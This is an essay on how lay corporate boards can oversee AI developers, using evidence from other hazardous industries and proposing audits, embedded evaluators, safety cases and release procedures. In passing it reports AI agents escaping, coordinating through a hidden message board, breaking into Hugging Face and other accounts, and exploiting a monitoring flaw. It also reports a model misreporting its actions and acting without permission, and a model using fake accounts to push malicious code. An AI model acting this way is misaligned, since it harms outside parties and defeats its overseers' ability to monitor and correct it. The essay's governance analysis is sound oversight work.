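The record mostly suggests that Altman was not pandering to people who wanted caution. If he had been, he would have delayed models that his own evidence had cleared and later released them unchanged. Instead, the delays produced new safeguards. Before OpenAI released Astra, it trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and added new monitoring. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its expanded monitoring system, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself and already knew what kind of attack to look for, so a new kind might be harder to catch.

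Pandering to investors or colleagues who wanted a release is harder to rule out. OpenAI went ahead with Astra even though the model's reduced monitorability was evidence for delay. This was pandering only if the leaders privately thought delay was right, and their published reasoning suggests they did not. The theory also applies best when a leader's job is at risk. There is no public evidence that anyone was close to dismissing Altman in the second half of 2026, so these months are a weak test of what he would do to keep his job.

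The evidence on concealment is better, and most of it favours the companies. OpenAI disclosed the September incident, which outsiders would probably have missed. On 28 July it had disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to get into a few accounts on other services. Anthropic revealed its three break-ins nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. That fits the prediction that managers disclose sooner when they expect others to find out, but OpenAI's news may instead have led Anthropic to search its own records. Outsiders don't know when Anthropic's managers learned of each break-in, so they cannot tell whether the managers delayed disclosure.

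The July attack also exposes a gap in the theory, which assumes that the leader knows about an incident and decides whether to tell the board. According to Forlini, OpenAI staff said in August that the agents had been cooperating for months through a message board its employees did not know about. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Its leaders apparently had little to hide before July because the warnings had not reached them or nobody had understood them. Harsher penalties for concealment would not have helped the SSC then, because it needed the company to look for trouble where nobody was looking.

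## What do other hazardous industries show?

The 2026 pauses were six decisions at three companies, too few to show how much outside pressure contributed to them. Other hazardous industries provide much larger samples. American employers must log every injury that needs more than first aid, so researchers can compare thousands of workplaces whose owners were under different kinds of pressure.

### Earnings targets, debt and injuries

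Stein's model predicts that managers who need good figures now will cut spending that investors cannot see, and investors often cannot see safety spending because companies rarely report it separately. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether workers get hurt as a result. They singled out companies that met stock analysts' earnings forecasts exactly or beat them by no more than two cents a share, because earlier research had found that these companies manipulate their earnings more often than companies that beat forecasts comfortably. Managers have a strong motive to avoid missing a forecast. eBay's shares fell 22% when it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent, according to the researchers' summary of their study, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

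At companies that only just reached their earnings forecast, about 1 in 24 employees had a recorded injury, compared with 1 in 27 elsewhere, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The researchers summarize the difference as roughly 12%. Their data contained more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies, covering 2002 to 2011. Injuries at the companies that only just reached the forecast rose with output per worker and with cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision.

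Researchers cannot observe the pressure directly, and a company may match its forecast simply because analysts predicted well. Discretionary spending is also only a stand-in for safety spending. But the link was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised a company's insurance costs, and where companies relied on government contracts, which often exclude bidders with poor safety records. Any other explanation would also have to account for these differences.

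Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied companies that were short of money, using 43,721 yearly records from the workplaces of 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. They compared each workplace with itself over time. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22 percentage points of its assets, the injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries were correlated with past debt but not future debt, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing.

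A badly managed company might still both borrow too much and hurt more people. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for changes in cash that had little to do with how managers ran a workplace:

- In 2004 a tax holiday let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit dried up, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

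In all three cases, injuries moved in the opposite direction to cash flow, changing by between 8.4% and 11.9% for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow. Each test has flaws, so the argument depends on the three unrelated tests agreeing. Companies with debts due in the credit crisis already had different injury trends from the rest, and the oil test covers only 150 workplaces belonging to 19 companies.

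Pressure from lenders may also do harm. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its creditors gain a say in how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety then gets worse, and attributes this to the cost-cutting that creditors impose. Companies that break loan terms are already in trouble, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. Still, the creditors' intervention appears to have hurt workers, whose interests they did not represent, whereas earlier research had mostly stressed the benefits of monitoring by creditors.

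But more money does not always make work safer. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* that American metal mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules when world metal prices rose. Price changes that only gave a mine more cash had the opposite effect. When ore is worth more, a mine loses more money for each hour it stops for safety. AI developers face both effects at once. The money Anthropic raised at its listing makes a delay easier to afford, but booming demand for its models makes each week of delay more expensive.

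### Two private-equity studies that disagree

Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually aim to sell them within three to seven years. The new owners have far more control than ordinary shareholders, so buyouts show what happens when outsiders take charge of a company.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that workplaces became safer after private equity buyouts, although many politicians and journalists have described private equity firms as aggressive cost-cutters. They followed 395 workplaces through 114 buyouts of listed companies between 1997 and 2007, and matched each workplace with up to five similar ones that had no buyout. Injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% of their earlier average, relative to the matched workplaces. The fall began in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth.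 Government inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just hiding injuries.

The fall was no larger where the new owners replaced the board's chair or added directors, and it was, if anything, smaller where they replaced the chief executive. Executives instead described closer monitoring throughout the company and a willingness to accept lower profits for a year or two. This is some evidence that routine information matters more than who holds the top job, although owners may replace the leaders of companies already in worse shape. The new owners may also have picked companies that were about to improve.

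*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) reached a much more negative conclusion about nursing homes. The data covered 1,674 homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals, and 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. A before-and-after comparison with other for-profit homes showed deaths rising by only about 2%, but this missed some of the harm because the homes had started admitting healthier patients after the buyouts.

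To correct for this, the researchers used the fact that patients tend to choose a nearby home, because how far a patient lives from a home should have little to do with how ill she is. They found that going to a private-equity home raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by 11%. About one patient in six dies in that period, so the increase is nearly two extra deaths per hundred patients. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The method corrects for differences between patients better than for differences between homes, since buyers may have picked homes that differed in ways the data don't record.

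Who pays for the harm probably explains much of the disagreement. When a factory worker is injured, her employer loses work time and pays fines and higher insurance premiums, and other workers may ask for more pay to do a dangerous job. A nursing home gets about 75% of its revenue from the government, at daily rates that don't depend on quality, and patients respond weakly or not at all to published ratings. Gupta and colleagues found that quality fell mainly in homes that relied most on Medicare. An owner more focused on profit therefore has more reason to prevent factory injuries than to pay for nursing assistants.

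The effect of a buyout on safety also depends on the kind of ownership it replaced. Cohn and colleagues found that injuries fell most at companies with many analysts and fast-trading shareholders, and did not fall in a small sample of companies that had already been private. Leaving the stock market may have freed managers from the quarterly pressure that Caskey and Ozel studied. Gilje and Wittry (2022) support this reading in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, which found that safety in American coal mines got worse under listed companies, mainly in the mines whose productivity rose most. By contrast, most of the nursing homes' previous owners may never have faced quarterly pressure.

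In both studies, more debt went with worse results. Injuries fell less after buyouts that added more debt, though that estimate is imprecise, and care got worse mainly in nursing homes with larger liabilities.

### Are expert directors more cautious?

Banks offer a test of whether a board's knowledge makes a company safer. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, compared American banks before and during the 2007–2008 crisis. Before the crisis, banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and performed slightly better than other banks. During the crisis, they performed much worse.

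Banks choose their directors, so a bank that was planning complicated investments may have recruited people who understood them. Minton, Taillard and Williamson found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve anything. They think the experts supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. If they are right, expertise helped directors pursue the aims they already had, and shareholders' aims did not include protecting taxpayers from a collapse.

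Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how much power just over seventy large American bank holding companies gave to the people who controlled their risks. It covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive, how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. The link with extreme losses also held across 1995 to 2010.

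Cautious banks may both appoint strong risk officers and avoid dangerous loans, so the officers may not have caused the difference. The two studies are still consistent, because risk was higher where knowledgeable people had no duty to limit it and lower where they had rank and the specific job of saying no. Paul Christiano's seat on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) looks closer to the second arrangement, because it comes with a veto and a duty to the mission.

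### How boards use dismissal

Boards of large American companies dismiss about 2% of their chief executives a year. *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) uses a model to explain this low rate. The model resembles the earlier worked example of dismissal, except that the board judges the leader by the company's profits. Taylor inferred from the actual dismissals how costly directors seemed to consider firing a chief executive.

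Taylor's model matches the data only if the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor concluded that most of this figure reflected entrenchment, such as directors' personal reluctance to dismiss someone they work with, rather than a real cost to shareholders. Without entrenchment, shareholder value in the model would be 3% higher. However, the estimated cost also includes the effects of anything the model leaves out. For instance, directors who seem reluctant to dismiss a chief executive out of friendship may have good reason to fear that staff would leave too.

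Boards also seem to dismiss chief executives for things they did not cause. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan (2015) collected 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. A board judging its chief executive should first subtract the effect of industry-wide changes. But the chance of dismissal doubled when an industry's performance dropped from the best tenth to the worst tenth.

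The obvious explanation is that boards blame leaders for bad luck. Another is that boards may be reacting sensibly, because they can learn more about a leader's ability in hard times than in good ones. The researchers also had to rely largely on press reports to decide which departures were dismissals, and companies often disguise dismissals as retirements.

If AI developers followed the same pattern, leaders would be less likely to lose their jobs while demand was booming, whatever their safety record, and more likely to lose them after a disaster at a competitor, even if they had been careful themselves.

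### What Boeing's board did not ask

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Much of what outsiders know about the board's role comes from a September 2021 ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery in a shareholder lawsuit. At that stage the judge had to take the shareholders' claims as true, but they had based many of them on Boeing's internal documents.

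The directors had followed the MAX's cost, its schedule and its competition with Airbus. But according to the ruling, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and safety was not a regular item at board meetings. The risks the audit committee dealt with were mainly financial. Managers had no standing instruction to bring safety problems to the directors, and the directors had no way to see employees' safety complaints.

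After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the directors that the aircraft was safe. The directors held their first call about the crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. They did not seriously consider grounding the aircraft, and they decided to delay any investigation of their own while regulators conducted theirs.

A Boeing director didn't need an engineering degree to ask what the software did, why the manual omitted it, or how likely another crash was. In December 2018, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, a number any director could have understood. But the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, so experts might have reassured a director who asked.

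Boeing's board created a permanent safety committee in August 2019 and dismissed chief executive Dennis Muilenburg that December. His successor, David Calhoun, had been the board's lead independent director during both 737 MAX crashes. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The new committee and chief executive had not been enough to fix how Boeing built aircraft.

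### The duty to monitor

Directors' duty to try to ensure that their company obeys the law dates from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case. They can breach it by never setting up a system for reporting problems to the board, or by setting one up and then knowingly ignoring the problems reported through it. For the next two decades, shareholders rarely won such cases.

*Marchand v. Barnhill*, which Delaware's Supreme Court decided in June 2019, made directors' duty of oversight more demanding. The ice-cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had seen test results showing contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report such results. Blue Bell argued that it had followed government food rules and that managers had briefed the board on operations. The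 court found this insufficient because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food, so the directors had to try to oversee it themselves.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing and let shareholders' claims against its directors go ahead. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The company also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

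The duty suits lay overseers because they can meet it without judging any technical question. They only have to make sure that someone reports to them on the central danger, meet to discuss it, and respond to warnings. A board that listens to a reassuring presentation every quarter and believes it will almost certainly be safe in court, because shareholders must show bad faith, not just poor judgement. If shareholders do win, the damages go to the company rather than the passengers.

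The directors of OpenAI's operating company and of Anthropic owe this duty too. A court could plausibly call model safety mission critical for a company that sells little besides AI models. Courts have applied the duty more readily to lawbreaking than to lawful business risks, but California's transparency act makes some of those risks unlawful by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The quarterly staff reports that directors must receive under the act could also become evidence that a board had been warned. Directors who then did nothing would find it harder to claim good faith.

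### Inspections by other nuclear operators

America's nuclear operators went further and gave boards access to technical reviewers from outside the company. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers from other operators. The teams watch the staff work, compare their work with agreed industry standards, and grade the plant. INPO tells the chief executive the results, and a poor grade can raise the plant's insurance costs.

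The clearest example of INPO's influence is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In March 1987 the government regulator ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism of the managers to the owner's board, and early in 1988 the company's chairman and president announced that they were leaving. People who ran reactors elsewhere had told the directors plainly that the management was at fault, so the directors did not have to assess the reactor themselves.

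INPO may not have been able to do this alone. The plant was losing money every day it stayed shut, and only the regulator could let it reopen. Reviewers can also miss things. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, neither INPO nor the regulator caught the acid corrosion that had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid before workers found it in 2002.

Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by about 2000. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and operators learned that reliable plants earn more.

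The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its grades of nuclear plants confidential, which encourages operators to be frank but prevents the public from checking its work. When INPO was founded, most operators had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing their plants to one another. An AI developer that opened its training systems to a competitor's engineers could reveal its most valuable secrets.

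### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers resemble nursing homes in that customers struggle to judge safety and much of the harm may fall on people who are not customers. They resemble mines during a price boom in that stopping work has become very expensive. In both industries, owners who wanted more output or profit got it partly by reducing safety. This is a reason to expect an effect in the same direction at AI developers, but not one of 11% or 12%.

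The workplace studies were possible because injuries were frequent and measurable. A researcher would need roughly 1,150 independent incidents in each of two equally large groups of AI developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% difference in their incident rates. AI developers disclosed only a handful of serious incidents in 2026. Including near misses would help, but companies would first have to agree on what counts as one.

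Even plentiful data on small harms can mislead a board about large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180 people. Investigators found that managers under intense pressure to cut costs had removed a replacement pressure valve from draft budgets in each of the two previous years, as Cohn and colleagues recount. Yet the refinery's record on everyday injuries had been improving, and an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken this for evidence that the plant was safe. An AI developer whose models give fewer rude or false answers each year could similarly mistake that improvement for evidence that it is in little danger of losing control of them.

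Boards in older industries can also rely on standards that took decades to develop. INPO's reviewers know what a well-run control room looks like, and a bank's risk officer can compare this year's bad loans with those of earlier recessions. AI evaluators still disagree about which tests matter, and some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. A reviewer may therefore be unable to give an AI developer's board as clear a verdict as Peach Bottom's owner received.

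Listeria, faulty sensors and corroding steel were all known hazards, and someone at Blue Bell already had the test results. Better reporting could have brought that information to the directors. It would have helped OpenAI's board less before July 2026, because employees did not yet know that the company's agents were cooperating.

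## What makes oversight by non-experts work better?

A board of non-experts oversees an AI developer best when it gets evidence from people the chief executive does not control, and when it can act on that evidence without firing anyone. Some evidence supports the first condition. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, engineers from other companies told the directors that the company's managers were at fault, and evaluators have found weaknesses during short visits to AI developers. There is much less evidence on how to make a board's threats credible.

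### Auditors and staff who report to the board

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work and report to the board rather than to the managers they check. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that internal audit can be the independent ally that part-time directors need inside the company. For example, an auditor could pick five releases at random, list the tests that the safety framework required, search the logs to see whether staff had run them, and report the results in a form any director could understand.

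ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI's directors could use an auditor to find out how many of those incidents reached the board, and how quickly.

The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to set up internal checking teams by the end of 2026, so internal audit is only partly a proposal. Nobody seems to have measured what it does for safety at an AI developer, so the best evidence for it is indirect and comes from bank risk officers. Internal audit costs little compared with training a model. It fails if auditors depend on the chief executive for their pay and promotion, which a board can prevent by hiring and paying the head of audit itself. It also fails if auditors only confirm that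 a test took place without asking whether it was any good.

Auditors mostly look for departures from known procedures, so researchers are more likely to notice a new danger. California already requires large developers to pass anonymous staff reports to their directors every quarter. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a stronger channel for a possible US government project to build advanced AI. Leaders would have to resolve each complaint, and a representative would argue the case so that the complainant could stay anonymous. For emergencies, the paper suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

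A direct line to the board does little good if staff are afraid to use it. OpenAI's staff may be afraid, since the company dismissed Mikita Balesni after he, by his account, discussed his concerns with a board member. Directors could instead interview a few randomly chosen safety researchers each quarter, so that talking to a director would not mark anyone as a complainer. The interviews would take researchers' time, and some researchers would still say nothing.

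### Outsiders working inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. In a smaller pilot that February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models, as described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

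The best evidence for embedded assessors comes from two three-week visits. METR reported in March that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. At OpenAI, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Both visits revealed faults that the companies' own staff had missed or not yet repaired, but neither visit is known to have changed a release decision.

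Anthropic announced its full programme on 15 October, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out most of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with office space and access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Findings without Anthropic's approval; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
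| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
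| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records and saved versions of the model from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models, documents and researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | "Deep access", without details | General findings; OpenAI's researchers are its main audience |

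Anthropic also bars METR from seeing customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. But METR can examine Anthropic's practices generally, while OpenAI gave each assessor a specific task. METR can set its own priorities within its task at OpenAI.

Critics quickly objected that OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams. The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed also saw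 the terms as a retreat.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance. One of its managers described the access as deep and focused on the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims.

The critics are right about the promise, since employees can normally read Slack and talk freely to colleagues. The limits on Slack matter particularly to a board, because the 2023 case against Altman relied heavily on internal messages. thezvi makes a more serious objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A board without technical expertise needs that kind of check most. Still, the assessments could settle some narrower questions that directors couldn't settle themselves.

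The SSC could get more from the programme than the public does. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. The SSC could ask for a list of these refusals and the reason for each. It could also read the full 61-page report from the summer pilot, of which the public got only a broad summary. Neither company's reported terms give assessors a direct channel to directors or trustees, although adding one would take little effort.

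Embedding an assessor puts a developer's secrets at risk, because the assessor could take them to a competitor or have them stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

Capture is a further danger because developers choose their assessors, and an assessor who wants access again may soften its criticism without being asked. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank can't switch to a friendlier inspector when it dislikes a report.

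### Safety cases that a director can follow

A director may learn little from even honest test results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. OpenAI began using them in 2026.

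Apollo's work at OpenAI shows what the skeleton of such an argument could look like. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it into doing so.
3. It has not tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using it.
4. If it reasoned about doing so, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

A director without technical training can see that the third claim depends on the fourth, because if OpenAI cannot detect the reasoning, it may have missed attempts. The director should ask about the fourth claim first, especially for a model as hard to monitor as GPT-6 Astra. The director would not have known to ask this from a list of a hundred test scores.

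A clear safety case can still be wrong, and the people who write it usually want the release. The board therefore needs a reviewer whose job is to argue against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of safety cases contain a serious flaw, and that the reviewer reports 60% of those flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer reports nothing, the chance of a serious flaw is about 9%. With a reviewer who reports only 20% of flaws, the chance is still about 17%, so the board has learned very little from the review.

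Anthropic already has something close to opposing review. It publishes reports on the risks from its models and lets METR criticise them. For one review, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But METR published its last review of Anthropic's August report on 5 November. A board deciding on a release would need the criticism before it voted, so it would have to allow time for the review and accept the delay.

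Safety cases can also become a formality. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, asks whether outside testing examines risk or mainly satisfies demands for accountability. One warning sign would be if a company's safety cases always supported the release it had already planned.

A newer problem is that an AI system may help write or check the case for its own release. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. A model could also mislead people deliberately. In a British government test in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to try to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code.

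Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, asked eight researchers to judge five imagined cases in which an AI persuaded somebody at a developer to weaken its controls. In one, a chief executive relaxed safety standards. The typical rating for four of the five cases was at least "realistic", but the sample was very small and the researchers disagreed widely about which case was most dangerous. A board could require a named person to vouch for each claim in a report after checking the original results, and to disclose which parts an AI had drafted. This would slow work, and a tired employee might sign without checking.

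### A release decision, step by step

According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes acted without permission or turned to outside tools. Altman presented the decision as normal, saying the model would not have been good for users.

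Suppose management had wanted to release the model anyway. OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. What the SSC sees at each stage is not public, so the following procedure is a proposal.

1. Before testing starts, the committee receives a short list of results that would stop the release. One might be that the new model deceives users more often than the old one. The committee asks who chose the limits and whether the current model would pass. It records the limits and the date.
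2. After testing, it receives the safety case, with each result beside its limit and a list of any tests that staff skipped. It asks which results got worse and why. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the answers would be honesty and staying within its authority. It records who vouches for each claim.
3. An opposing reviewer sends the best argument against release. For example, if the model misreports its own actions, any safeguard that relies on those reports is weaker than it looks. The committee asks management and the reviewer what evidence would change their minds, and records the points on which they still disagree.
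4. The committee meets some of the testers without executives present. It asks whether they would release the model and whether anyone pressed them to change a result. It records how many objected, but not their names.
5. The committee votes. Here it would delay the release until a retrained version did no worse than GPT-6 Astra on both problems. It records its reasons, each member's vote, and a forecast of how often the retrained model will exceed its authority in use.
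6. Three months after any release, it receives the number of incidents and compares it with the forecast. If it is still holding the model back, it asks outside testers what they have found in the withheld version. It records who was right.

None of these steps requires a director to know how to train a model. Without the last one, a lay board learns very little from its own decisions. After a dozen releases, directors would know whose forecasts had been reliable and would have some evidence about delays. The procedure could easily add two or three weeks to a release, which is a substantial drawback for a company in a close race. It would fail if management initially set limits too loose for any model to breach.

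OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to write down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. A director could ask to see those conditions before reading the justification.

### Threats a board can afford to carry out

If a board's only sanction is dismissal, the leader can expect to get away with a lot. Limits agreed in advance help, because managers accept them before they know which product would be affected or how much money a delay would cost.

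Developers already use such limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and release. OpenAI's framework describes tiers of danger, but the company uses a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached one. That may be sensible, since a single test can mislead, but it leaves managers room to argue about the tier after they see the results.

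A rule OpenAI adopted in August is much easier for a lay board to enforce. If a monitoring alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the affected work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An auditor could check compliance by comparing two times in a log. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes setting the level at which staff must report a dangerous ability well below the level at which work must stop, which would give leaders some warning before they faced the harder decision about stopping work.

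Agreed limits fail when nobody enforces them. Microsoft ran an early test of GPT-4 in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI described in 2023 as a joint body that had to approve either company's release of models above a certain level of ability. Companies can also rewrite their limits, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A board could make this harder by requiring several months' notice and a published explanation before a limit is weakened, though this would also delay fixing a limit that turned out to be foolish.

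Milder sanctions, such as the SSC's power to hold back a model, let a board respond to smaller problems. Other boards could commission an outside investigation, require their own approval for large training runs, or move control of the safety budget away from the chief executive. If the committee votes on every release, an occasional refusal should also be less humiliating for the chief executive than a rare, public veto.

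Boards could discourage leaders from hiding incidents by paying them in shares that they receive only after several years and forfeit if they have hidden one. In the earlier example of a hidden incident, the leader needed to fear a penalty much worse than losing the job, and forfeiting these shares could be that penalty. It would do little to deter a founder who already owns shares worth billions. It could also make other executives afraid to admit honest mistakes, unless the rule covered only concealment.

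Dismissal has to remain possible, and a board can make it less risky by preparing. In the earlier worked example, the board thought an unknown replacement had a 0.7 chance of being careful, so dismissal after one incident was worthwhile only if the chance of a mass resignation was below 15%. If the board had already vetted a successor and put her chance of being careful at 0.8, the limit would rise to 25%. If it also had a plan that would halve the damage from a mass resignation, the limit would reach 50%.

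A board's plan for removing a chief executive would name a successor who has agreed to serve and include evidence that has been checked, a statement for staff, and retention offers for essential researchers. It would also set out who calls the largest investors and computing suppliers, and when. OpenAI's directors had little of this ready when they removed Sam Altman in 2023.

None of the large developers appears to have published a plan of this kind, though companies often keep succession plans private. A board can prepare most of it openly as a plan for the chief executive's illness or sudden departure, without revealing any doubts about him. But he may recommend a loyal deputy as his successor, or a weak one who makes him look indispensable. A plan also can't prevent a rival from offering jobs to the whole staff.

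### Experts and outsiders

Many of the people best able to check a developer's work have ties to developers. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher on the SSC, used to work at OpenAI and founded the research centre that METR split from in 2023. METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, but several developers give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Before Goodfire became one of OpenAI's assessors, OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

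These ties mean that a board has to trade knowledge against independence, though they don't show that anyone has held back criticism. In an invented example, a former employee finds 60% of serious flaws but reports only half of them, while an outsider finds 30% and reports 95% of them. Each brings the board about 30% of all flaws. If they work separately and their chances of finding a given flaw are unrelated, together they bring it about 50%. Even if the outsider finds only flaws that the former employee also finds, together they bring it 44%, because the outsider reports many that the former employee would have kept quiet about.

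A committee that mixes experts and non-experts is therefore probably better than one made up of only one or the other. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and give a board of technical experts binding authority over a government project's training runs. The bank studies are a reason to give such experts a clear duty to limit danger. These experts should also disclose their shareholdings and past employers, and stay out of decisions that affect their own former work.

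A proposed common fund would pay assessors, so that no developer paid or chose its own reviewer. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form an AI safety standards body by early 2027. It could set rules for assessors' independence, but its founders would be among the companies being assessed.

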